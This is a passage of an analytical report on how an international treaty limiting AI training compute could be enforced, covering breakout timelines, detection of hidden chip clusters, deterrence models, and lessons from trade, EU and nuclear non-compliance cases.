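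| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | How hard is the cluster to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Hard |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Probably hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

Under the draft's deadlines, inspectors who wait for the suspected state's explanation arrive six days after a complaint at the earliest. Even if the complaint came on the day the run began, a state with 1,000 H100s would be halfway to the ceiling by then. If the others took a week to notice, the run would be over before the inspectors arrived. A state with about 2,000 chips would finish the run within the six days, and one with 10,000 could finish five.

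These times are optimistic for the violator. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for one another, so doubling their number cuts the time by slightly less than half. The draft's figures also assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, using low-precision arithmetic. That is two and a half times the rate used in the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model. At the slower rate, 10,000 chips would need about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

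More importantly, 10²⁴ FLOP is the draft's legal limit, not a known danger level. Scher and colleagues chose it because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods and wanted a margin for better methods. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times as much computation, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. A state with 10,000 chips could therefore break the rule in 28 hours, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, which is why the table also shows 10²⁶. If that were the dangerous level, the same state would need about four months, and the draft's deadlines would be much less tight.

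Using more chips shortens a violator's training run but makes the cluster easier to find, perhaps before the run has started. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and only around 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. But they add that a state might generate the power secretly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

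### The enforcement breaking point

A violator's position improves over time as developers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a year a violator could train an equally capable model in a third of the time, or in the same time with a third of the chips. A project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four.

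In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a violation can be before each method of enforcement stops working, and called this size the method's "enforcement breaking point". They divided enforcement into stopping violations on monitored chips, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. Monitored chips remain under control however few of them a violation needs, because inspectors can watch each one and shut the building down if necessary. New chips are easier to track because they come from a handful of factories. Enforcement fails first at finding hidden chips.

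Smaller sites are harder to detect mostly because they need less cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller, because millions of ordinary businesses draw as much power as 100 H100s.

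The project in the example would therefore go from fairly visible to nearly invisible in about four years. Detection would take longer every year and might eventually not happen at all, so faster consultations or votes could not keep the response within its time budget. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by banning research into more efficient training, though such a ban is itself hard to verify.

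The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public images and could be too high or too low. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, while a government that deliberately hides its chips may be able to conceal larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. By their rough count, around a million of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world have no traceable owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary businesses, but the rest could include a large secret cluster.

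### Can the time to respond shrink while nothing seems to change?

Installing more chips can shorten a breakout, as better methods can. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop developing more capable AI but keep installing chips. The leader is six months ahead. If the other country secretly resumes development, how long does the leader keep its lead?

In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. The spread of ideas closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research moves at a steady speed a, the gap is G and the share closed each month is δ, the follower catches up with a paused leader after

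T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

The visible gap G stays the same during an honest pause, but the follower can put more chips into a secret programme each month, which raises a and shortens T. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up during the breakout, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. A monitoring system that needs ten months to discover a breakout would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

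Gan then asks when monitoring is good enough to deter a breakout. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. Suppose monitors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the other side has w months in which to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and a breakout does not pay if

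m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.38

With 12 months to respond, a 32% chance of catching the violator in time is enough to deter a government that weighs gains against losses, because the violator loses so much if it fails. But at that rate, a state determined to go ahead anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

As w shrinks, m must grow, and monitoring costs money. At the cost Gan assumes, the two countries stop finding the agreement worthwhile when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into a planned three-year pause. Each month the leader needs for consultation and preparation after a discovery shortens the agreement by about four months, so it lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month and until month 10.9 if it needs two.

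More evenly matched rivals have even less time. If the follower has as many chips as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement fails from the start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. This case matters because the US and China might be more evenly matched than the rivals in the main example.

#### How far to trust the dates

The direction of Gan's result is more reliable than the dates. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says that "no evidence guides" the values placed on survival and control, which determine the payoffs. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. If it doubled every three months, the agreement would last until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. A treaty that froze the number and quality of chips would remove the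 cause of the shrinkage.

The model contains no false alarms either, so a country never has to wonder whether a discovery is real. The only penalty for a violation is that the other country starts racing again. That threat may not be believable. When Gan used the scenario's estimate that a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after it discovered a breakout. The threat became believable only after six months of joint safety research had made a race less dangerous.

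### How late can a penalty come and still deter?

Gan assumes that a successful breakout is final and goes unpunished. Many violations are less dramatic. For example, a state that secretly runs more chips than it declared may gain a little each month, and a late penalty can still make it regret cheating.

Suppose cheating brings a gain g every month until the penalty arrives after T months, and the penalty then costs L every month for good. The state values next month's gains and losses at a fraction d of this month's. Added up over time, the gains are worth g(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d) and the losses L × dᵀ/(1 − d). Cheating does not pay if the losses are at least as large, which means that

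T ≤ ln(g / (g + L)) / ln(d)

If the monthly gain equals the monthly loss and d is 0.9, the penalty must arrive within about 6.6 months. If the gain is four times the loss, it must arrive within about 2.1 months. Counting only from the day the suspicions became public, the US took twelve weeks to blacklist Sophgo, which would meet the first limit but not the second.

The formula assumes that the violator always gets caught. If it might escape and keep the gains for good, the permitted delay is shorter:

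| Monthly gain compared with monthly loss | Longest delay if detection is certain | Longest delay if 80% of violators are caught |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 15.3 months | 13.2 months |
| Equal | 6.6 months | 4.5 months |
| Four times | 2.1 months | None |

In the bottom right case, even an immediate penalty would only just cancel the expected gain. Faster procedures cannot help there, so the parties would need a harsher penalty or better detection.

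The limit depends heavily on the government's patience. With d at 0.9 a month, a government values something a year away at only 28% of its value today, which might describe a leader who fears losing power or a war. If d is 0.99 instead, the limit for equal gains and losses rises from 6.6 months to 69. Nobody can measure d for a government, so the formula is more useful for comparing penalties than for setting a deadline. For example, with d at 0.9, the limit falls from 6.6 months to about 5.1 if everyone expects the parties to lift the penalty after a year. A violator that expects forgiveness is harder to deter, but the parties also need to offer an end to the penalty if they want the violator to comply again.

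The formula breaks down when the gain is decisive, meaning that later penalties can't hurt the violator. A state that expected its new model to give it military or economic dominance would expect to be able to ignore sanctions. L is then zero, and so is the longest permitted delay. Threatening larger sanctions doesn't help, because the violator doesn't expect to suffer from them. The other parties' only options are to stop the breakout before it succeeds or to make success look unlikely.

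### Why can't the others take the model back?

Even if the gain is not decisive, the other parties may be unable to undo it, because the violator may have kept a hidden copy of its model. The IAEA can account for nuclear material because moving a kilogram leaves a shortage where it was, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so no shortage shows up in the records.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models that developers have already released, and propose only to limit further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP. They would rather halt development early because, once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a treaty must control the running of models as well as their training, which requires more intrusive inspections.

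A stolen or hidden copy still needs chips to run on. By seizing or monitoring large clusters, the parties could prevent a violator from running thousands of copies at once, but not from running a few. The 400-billion-parameter model, whose training the MIRI draft forbids, takes up about 800 gigabytes. It could run on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them.

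How much the delay matters depends on what the model can do. If the danger comes from running it on a huge scale, such as to automate research, a late penalty that removes the chips still prevents most of the harm. But removing the chips comes too late if a single copy could help somebody design a biological weapon.

### Would a breakout be as fast or decisive as feared?

Training is only one stage of building a new model. Developers usually run many smaller experiments first, and afterwards they have to test the model and put it to use. The pessimistic assumption that everything is ready fits a state that stopped just before a planned run much better than one that has to assemble a team in secret. Each additional stage also gives the other states another chance to notice the violation.

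A violator may also gain less than it seems from passing the leader. In Gan's main example, a follower that breaks out on the first day, while the leader pauses for the full three years, overtakes the leader. It then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only reaching that level first is decisive, the breakout fails even though nobody responds to it. The temporary lead is dangerous only if the follower can use it before then, for example to launch a cyberattack.

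This is a good argument against panicking over a much weaker rival. It is less reassuring about an equal one, whose research would not slow down in the same way. The leader's margin may also be smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, half the time in Gan's example.

Estimates of how fast AI would then improve vary widely. In Gan's scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists. In the AI Futures Project forecasts that Gan cites, the median estimates range from 9 to 18 months, but the slow-end estimates range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. If progress were that slow, even a breakout discovered after a year might leave time for talks, an inspection and sanctions.

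The parties can also lengthen the breakout, which has the same effect on the budget as a faster response. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because it would also end the useful work that the chips do. Their draft instead lets the Council cap chip production and lets its technical body slow the connections between chips. Training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow cables could still serve its customers. Its owner would have to rewire the building in view of the inspectors' cameras before starting a forbidden training run.

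## Do early talks or early penalties work better?

Most treaty violations are slower and less dramatic than a breakout, and scholars have argued since the early 1990s about how to respond to them. The management school treats a violation as a problem for the parties to solve together, through talks and practical help. The enforcement school thinks states often cheat because they gain from it, and wants penalties large enough to outweigh the gain.

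### The case for talking first

Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the best-known defence of the management school in *On Compliance*. They argue that governments rarely decide to flout a treaty. A state need not sign one that goes against its interests, and after it signs, its officials mostly follow the rules out of routine. If a state breaks its commitment anyway, before suspecting bad faith they consider whether the text may be unclear, the government may lack the means to do what it promised, or the change may take longer than the treaty allowed.

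Penalties do not work well for any of these. Sanctions cannot clarify a rule, and they leave a poor government with less money to comply. Governments also seldom use them because they are expensive and hard to organise. The management school prefers to settle what the rule means, pay for technical help and make each state's conduct easier for the others to see.

Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general, because there is no way to say, for instance, how many peaceful borders would make up for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. They treat a general willingness to comply as a useful assumption and support it with examples. For example, the United States accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year, but Chayes and Chayes thought a neutral observer could have disputed every accusation except one about a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

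The three explanations do not explain every case. Some European states missed their targets under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, although its wording was clear, they had enough time, and governments with greater political capacity did no better than the rest.

### Easy promises are easy to keep

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is generally good but think the management school has drawn the wrong lesson from it. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that her district's orchestras still make few mistakes after losing three-quarters of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

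States also choose what their treaties require. Downs and his co-authors call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Many treaties with excellent compliance are shallow by this test. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and SALT II let each side's nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Such treaties need little enforcement because a state gains little by breaking them.

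Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. To protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, each must threaten to stop cooperating for two rounds after a violation. If both threaten never to cooperate again, the largest cut they can sustain is about 37%.

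The 1991 START treaty is evidence against the theory that deep treaties need penalties, since it cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40% and contained none. The theory's defenders reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the cuts may have been shallower than they looked. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can call any deep treaty that works without penalties shallow.

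Their warning still applies to AI. If governments set a training ceiling well above anything their companies planned to build, compliance would be nearly perfect but would provide very little evidence about how to enforce a lower one. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require a much larger change in behavior, since dozens of models had already passed it by 2025. Good compliance with mild environmental treaties is weak evidence that states would keep to that ceiling without penalties.

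### What happens after detection?

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought negotiators worried too much about catching violators and too little about how to respond. In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "After Detection – What?" (1961), he argued that the threat of detection deters violators only if they expect to end up worse off. A violator might discourage the other parties from responding, find a way around their response, or absorb it.

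Iklé expected the injured government to hesitate, because it may have other plans that matter more than punishing a violation that has already succeeded. He did not expect world opinion to help for long, because "memory is so short". He distinguished two kinds of military response. A restorative response only returns the injured side to where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming the tests it had given up. This is a weak deterrent, since the violator gains if nobody catches it and loses little if somebody does. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if it had never cheated, but the injured state must be willing to accept the sacrifices it requires.

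Many people's first idea for enforcing an AI treaty is a restorative response, in which the other parties resume training if one of them trains a forbidden model. This is the only response in Gan's model of a paused AI race. Iklé's reasoning suggests it would do little to deter a government that would be content to race.

The naval limits that the great powers agreed in Washington in 1922 give his worry some support. According to Downs and colleagues, Japan broke them often and in secret, and its cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew of or suspected. Two American aircraft carriers were also about 3,000 tons over the limit. Nobody tried firm penalties, so we cannot know whether they would have worked.

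Roberts (2001) adds, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them, a difficulty that hardly arose between two superpowers. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. A secret training run might threaten everyone if the model were dangerous enough, but governments that doubted the danger would have little reason to give up trade to punish it.

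### Persuasion with penalties behind it

A regulator can talk first and still be ready to punish. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes this as an enforcement pyramid. At the base, officials try to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, they move up to a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence, and finally revocation. They move up when the company resists and back down when it cooperates. Most cases should end at the base, because companies know that harsher penalties can follow.

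The argument rests partly on Braithwaite's fieldwork with mine safety and nursing home inspectors. Managers often had mixed motives. Many cared about their residents and resented inspectors who treated them as crooks, while some would exploit any inspector who never punished. Friendly inspectors also learned more, because staff would privately tell them where the problems were. Ayres and Braithwaite quote an American price-control official from the Second World War who reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would obey if they believed the 5% would be punished. These figures are one official's impression, but they illustrate why a regulator might need penalties even if almost everybody means well.

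An enforcement pyramid also needs penalties between the mildest and the harshest. If a regulator's only penalty is to revoke a television station's licence, it will rarely dare to use it, and the station knows this. The parties to an AI treaty would have the same problem if their only penalty were a complete trade embargo on a major power. Threats of smaller penalties, such as suspending research exchanges or stopping chip deliveries, would be more credible.

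The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. A nursing home, unlike a state, has no vote on its regulator's budget. It also expects to meet the inspectors again. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails against a purely self-interested firm that deals with the regulator only once. A state attempting a decisive breakout is much like that firm, because it does not expect to need anyone's goodwill afterwards.

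Escalating through the levels also takes time. With six levels and two weeks at each of the first five, the parties would reach the top level after ten weeks. That is soon enough to interrupt the 104-day training run on 10,000 H100s described earlier. With 100,000 chips, the run would finish before the warning letter was sent.

### How Russia stopped making CFCs

The management school's favourite example is the non-compliance procedure of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A party that cannot meet its obligations may report itself. A committee of ten parties discusses the case and advises the full membership on how to respond. The membership can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the party's treaty rights.

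Industrial countries had to stop producing CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996. In 1995 Russia, whose economy had collapsed, told the other parties that it would miss the deadline and asked for more time. That December the other parties supported international funding for Russia but made the money depend on its progress and reporting, and they restricted its exports of the chemicals. They adopted the decision over Russia's objection. Foreign donors then helped pay to close the factories, and Russia ended CFC production in December 2000, almost five years late.

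Much of this fits Chayes and Chayes's account. Russia lacked the means to comply, reported the problem and stopped violating the agreement after it received help. But the help came with conditions and trade limits, so the case also fits the pyramid. Nobody can tell how Russia would have behaved if the money had come without conditions.

Downs and colleagues call the Montreal Protocol shallow because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. This may be fair for countries that were already switching to substitutes. It fits Russia less well, because Russia had factories to close and little money to do it.

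The parties could also tolerate the delay because five more years of Russian CFCs did additional damage but did not give Russia a lasting advantage over the states that had complied. If a state asked for five more years to finish a forbidden AI model, granting the request would give it the whole benefit of the violation.

### Settling before the ruling

Trade disputes provide far more cases. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Busch and Reinhardt, 2000) covers how more than 600 of them escalated and ended between 1948 and 1999, under the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the GATT. About three-fifths ended before a panel ruled. More recent totals are similar. According to WITA (2026), an American trade association, governments requested consultations 631 times from 1995 to 2024, and these requests led to 376 panels and 297 panel reports. About 40% of the requests had not led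 to a panel, and 53% had not led to a report. Some of these cases were still pending, and some complainants had merged their cases or given up, so the settlement rate is lower than these shares suggest.

Busch and Reinhardt think talks under the GATT succeeded in large part because the complainant could always ask for a ruling, even though the GATT authorised retaliation only once in its history. Before a ruling, a deal is attractive to the accused state because it does not know how badly it will lose or what the complainant will do next. The ruling removes that uncertainty, so a government willing to ignore the panel then has less reason to make concessions.

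For an AI treaty, this suggests setting the date of the finding when consultation begins, so that the suspected state negotiates knowing when a decision is due. The MIRI draft sets no such deadline, so a suspected state could reasonably hope that no finding would ever be made.

States keep bringing complaints to the WTO even though its appeals body has stopped working, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing. States filed more complaints in 2025 than in any year since 2019, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). Governments evidently still get something from consultations, but requesting them takes little effort, so the number of requests is weak evidence of success.

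Trade disputes also differ from disputes over hidden training runs because the tariff or subsidy at issue is usually public. The two sides can therefore compromise, which is much harder if one of them denies that a training run took place. Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010), in *Dispute Settlement as Rule Clarification or Enforcement?*, describe two views of the trade dispute system, one in which it forces states to obey and another in which it works out what complicated rules mean. The tariff or subsidy is usually public under both views.

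### When talks replace enforcement

The European Union shows how an enforcer can drift from talks backed by penalties to talks alone. The European Commission can open an infringement case against a member state that breaks EU law, take it to the EU's Court of Justice and ask for a fine. It opened 95 cases in 1978 and 1,952 in 2004. *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone, 2022) found that between 2004 and 2018 the number of new cases fell by 67% and the number sent to the court fell by 87%.

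Kelemen and Pavone tested several innocent explanations. If states had become more law-abiding, complaints from the public should have fallen, but they reached record levels as the EU grew. If the Commission had dropped small cases to concentrate on important ones, the court should have assigned more of the remaining cases to its larger panels of judges, but it did not. Hofmann points to another change, the growth of private lawsuits in national courts, which the Commission had encouraged. Kelemen and Pavone reply that private and official cases had risen together for decades, so one had not substituted for the other.

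The study also included interviews with 24 people, 17 of them Commission insiders. Many described a political motive for EU Pilot, a round of talks that the Commission made compulsory before most cases could begin. José Manuel Barroso, who became Commission president in 2004, needed governments to support his policies, and their leaders kept confronting him about infringement cases he had not known about. Nearly all of the Commission's career officials opposed the change. When EU Pilot became optional in 2016, the number of cases recovered only partly. Officials had become reluctant to build cases that their superiors would probably drop after private talks with the government concerned.

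Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), in *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, object that the figures leave out a constant flow of letters, meetings and informal inspections, which they consider effective. They add that new cases rose by 13% in 2020. Condinanzi coordinated Italy's office for resolving such cases, so he knew this informal pressure well, but as a representative of the accused government. Both accounts could be right, because a count of formal cases does not measure how often governments obeyed after informal pressure.

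Condinanzi and colleagues complain that the Commission may keep a case open indefinitely without acting. In a dispute over waste in the Campania region, Italy received a fine eight years after the case began, and seven years later it was still paying the full amount despite significant progress. A penalty like this comes too late to prevent the harm, and because it does not shrink as the problem does, it gives the government little reward for improving.

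The data are therefore better evidence of how the enforcer behaves than of whether talks make states comply. An institution that needs favours from the states it polices has a reason to keep talking, and it may get out of the habit of enforcing. The secretariat of an AI treaty would probably depend on the treaty's most powerful members for money and access to data centres, and those are the members it would most need to be able to confront.

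### Threats, sanctions and the hard cases

Research on economic sanctions comes closest to testing penalties against governments that resist them. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of the cases they studied from the First World War to 2000. Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition and accepted only five of its 40 successes, mainly because he thought force had settled many of the others or the target had never really conceded.

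These figures mostly leave out threats that worked, because a government that gives in to a threat never suffers the sanctions. Daniel Drezner, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), found that many disputes ended at the threat stage and that targets conceded more in those disputes than in the ones that went on to sanctions. But the states that give in to threats are mostly those that would find sanctions painful and don't care much about the issue, which leaves the most stubborn states to face sanctions. The larger concessions therefore don't show that threats are stronger than sanctions.

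This selection can make the better method look worse. Suppose that of 100 violations, 60 come from confusion and 40 are deliberate. The parties try talks in every case and use penalties where talks fail.

| Cause of the violation | Talks succeed | Penalties succeed in the remaining cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 50 of 60 (83%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Deliberate choice | 4 of 40 (10%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
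| All cases | 54 of 100 (54%) | 21 of 46 (46%) |

Talks have the higher overall success rate, but penalties succeed more often for each of the two kinds of violation. Some of the 54 states that complied during talks may have done so because they expected penalties next. Because governments do not assign sanctions at random, researchers would have to find similar violations that received different responses to compare the methods fairly.

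Selection also makes it hard to tell whether sanctions work better when imposed gradually or all at once. Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to "slam the hammer", because gradual sanctions give the target time to find new suppliers and organise support at home. But governments tend to act hardest against weak targets or when they care most about the issue, so a better record for sudden sanctions would not prove that suddenness was the reason. Fast, severe sanctions do not always succeed, either. The UN imposed a nearly complete trade embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, but Iraq left only after a war.

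The advice is easier to defend for AI chips than for trade in general, because a state that expects to lose access to chips in three months can stockpile them now. Parties that intend to cut off supplies should therefore do it in one step, even if they raise other penalties slowly.

### What does an extension reveal?

Talks backed by penalties need a deadline after which the penalties begin, and the suspected state must believe that they will. The deadline is more believable if the penalty is ready before it expires and the accusers would still want to impose it afterwards. The US threat to stop Air France's Los Angeles flights in 1978 met both conditions, since the United States had named the flights and the date, and stopping them would have done it little harm.

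The suspected state must also be able to avoid the penalty by complying. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares threatening someone who cannot control their behaviour to threatening a new puppy for wetting the floor. A government that does not know where its companies' chips are cannot account for them within days, however severe the penalty.

Extending a deadline gives the suspected state information about its accusers. Suppose the state thinks there is a 60% chance that they are serious, and that bluffing accusers always extend while serious ones do so 30% of the time. Of 100 groups of accusers, 18 of the 60 serious ones would extend, along with all 40 bluffers. After one extension, the chance that the accusers are serious falls to 18 out of 58, or 31%. If the same rates apply to a second extension, it falls to 12%.

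Extending a deadline damages the accusers' credibility much less if they have a visible reason. Suppose the suspected state has just opened the disputed building, and 90% of serious accusers would then extend the deadline. If the accusers extend it, the chance that they are serious falls only from 60% to 57%. The Montreal Protocol's members did roughly this when they gave Russia extra time in return for reports and progress. Accusers who want to keep their credibility should state in advance what would earn an extension and how long it would last.

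Extensions sometimes succeed. An American law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business by January 2025. President Trump postponed enforcement several times, and ByteDance completed a deal in January 2026. The year's delay was tolerable because TikTok could still be sold.

### Late reports, unclear limits and hidden runs

A late report on chip numbers looks most like the violations that Chayes and Chayes describe. The ministry may be short of staff, or a company may have sent it bad records. A reminder and an offer of technical help make sense, along with a fixed date for the corrected report and a small automatic penalty if the state misses it. The European record is a reason to set that date at the start, before anyone has a political motive to be patient. Repeated gaps at the same data centre should not be treated this leniently.

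Disputes over unclear limits are closer to trade cases. The parties might disagree about whether a company that trains a model in two stages, several months apart, has to add up the computation from both. The accused state could have an honest argument, and penalising it before a ruling would be unfair. Longer definitions would not settle every such case because, as Chayes and Chayes point out, detail creates its own loopholes. Talks with a ruling already scheduled are the better response, provided the disputed training stops in the meantime. It also matters when the state raised the question, since a state that was honestly unsure could have asked before starting the run.

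A concealed training run is much less like the management school's cases. A government that has gathered 10,000 H100s in a disguised building probably knows how many it has, and is unlikely to have hidden the building because it misunderstood the rules. The closest arms control example is Japan's secret shipbuilding, where the other powers' patience brought no visible benefit. But past sanctions give little reason to expect a determined government to back down quickly, so the parties should prefer penalties that also slow the run, such as cutting off replacement chips, foreign cloud services and maintenance.

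The hardest case to classify is a hidden run by a private company whose government says it knew nothing. An offer of help can be informative here, as it was with Russia. The other parties could offer to send inspectors within two days to help the government find the chips and shut them down. A government that had lost control of its company would have good reason to accept, though it might worry about what else the inspectors would see. If it refused both the inspectors and any other way of stopping the run, it would be much harder to believe that it only needed help.

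## What happened in nuclear and missile cases?

The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has handled more non-compliance cases than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, counted eight states that the agency's staff had reported to its Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments. The board found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in non-compliance, but did not find South Korea or Egypt so.

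Under the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the board. If the board finds non-compliance, it "shall report" this to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The statute covers this procedure in part of one paragraph and sets no deadline for the finding or the referral. Governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Findlay thinks they prefer to keep the definition vague because the rules might one day apply to them.

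This leaves a lot of room for judgement. The Director General can avoid the word "non-compliance" if the evidence is weak, if a milder report might persuade the state to cooperate, or if the word would push the case to the Security Council too soon. The board can also find non-compliance but delay the referral. Findlay defends this flexibility because no two cases have been alike. But in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, who once ran the agency's inspections, draws on North Korea and Iran to argue for a prompt response to violations.

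The easier cases ended quickly. Romania's new government itself reported its predecessor's violation in 1992, and Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programmes. In 2007, the Director General only had to threaten to take a dispute with Egypt to the board, and Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days. None of these governments was determined to keep a weapons programme. The cases below are harder, and there was no agency to judge the last one.

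| Case | First evidence | Finding or public accusation | First major penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Mid-1992 | 1 April 1993 | UN sanctions, October 2006 |
| Iran, first finding | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | UN sanctions, December 2006 |
| Iran, second finding | 2019 | 12 June 2025 | Return of UN sanctions, September 2025, by a separate procedure |
| Syria | September 2007 | 9 June 2011 | None from the UN over the reactor |
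| Russia (missiles) | 2013 | July 2014 | US trade restrictions on two companies, December 2017 |

### North Korea: a quick finding with nothing behind it

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in December 1985. The treaty required it to conclude an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within 18 months, but it took more than six years. On 4 May 1992 it declared its nuclear material, and inspectors arrived three weeks later. Their analysis of the plutonium did not match North Korea's account of when it had produced the material.

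The agency gave North Korea several chances to correct its declaration. In December 1992, Director General Hans Blix asked for "visits" to two suspected waste sites, a gentler term than "special inspections", which are inspections beyond the routine ones. North Korea kept the inspectors out, and in February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection. The United States showed the board satellite photographs of one site, the first time board members had seen a government's intelligence. The board supported Blix.

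On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, by 28 votes to two with four abstentions, and Blix reported the case to the Security Council five days later. After more than a month of consultations, the Council only "called upon" North Korea to comply, because China opposed anything stronger. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still did not admit inspectors to the two sites.

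In the spring of 1994, North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, which made it much harder to work out how much plutonium the country had produced. On 10 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency cut off most technical aid, and three days later North Korea left the agency. The United States was preparing to seek UN sanctions when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and restarted talks. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, the plutonium freeze that was still in force during the Kumchang-ri dispute.

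The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the US accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the NPT in January 2003. The board reported the country to the Security Council again that February, but the Council could not agree on a response. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the first finding.

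Those who favour early pressure can point out that the IAEA acted quickly but the Security Council did not. North Korea learned that a finding against it would have few consequences, and it agreed to the freeze only when sanctions looked likely. Those who favour patience can reply that North Korea announced its withdrawal within weeks of the demand for a special inspection, and that talks produced a freeze when the finding had not. The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon and work on two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished.

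Both accounts fit the events, and neither makes the order of steps in 1993 look wise. The board forced a confrontation before the Council had agreed on a penalty, so it put inspectors' access at risk without gaining much leverage. The freeze then left the original question unanswered. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later succeeded Blix, criticised the deal because inspectors could not resume investigating the plutonium North Korea had already made.

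### Iran: three years before the first finding

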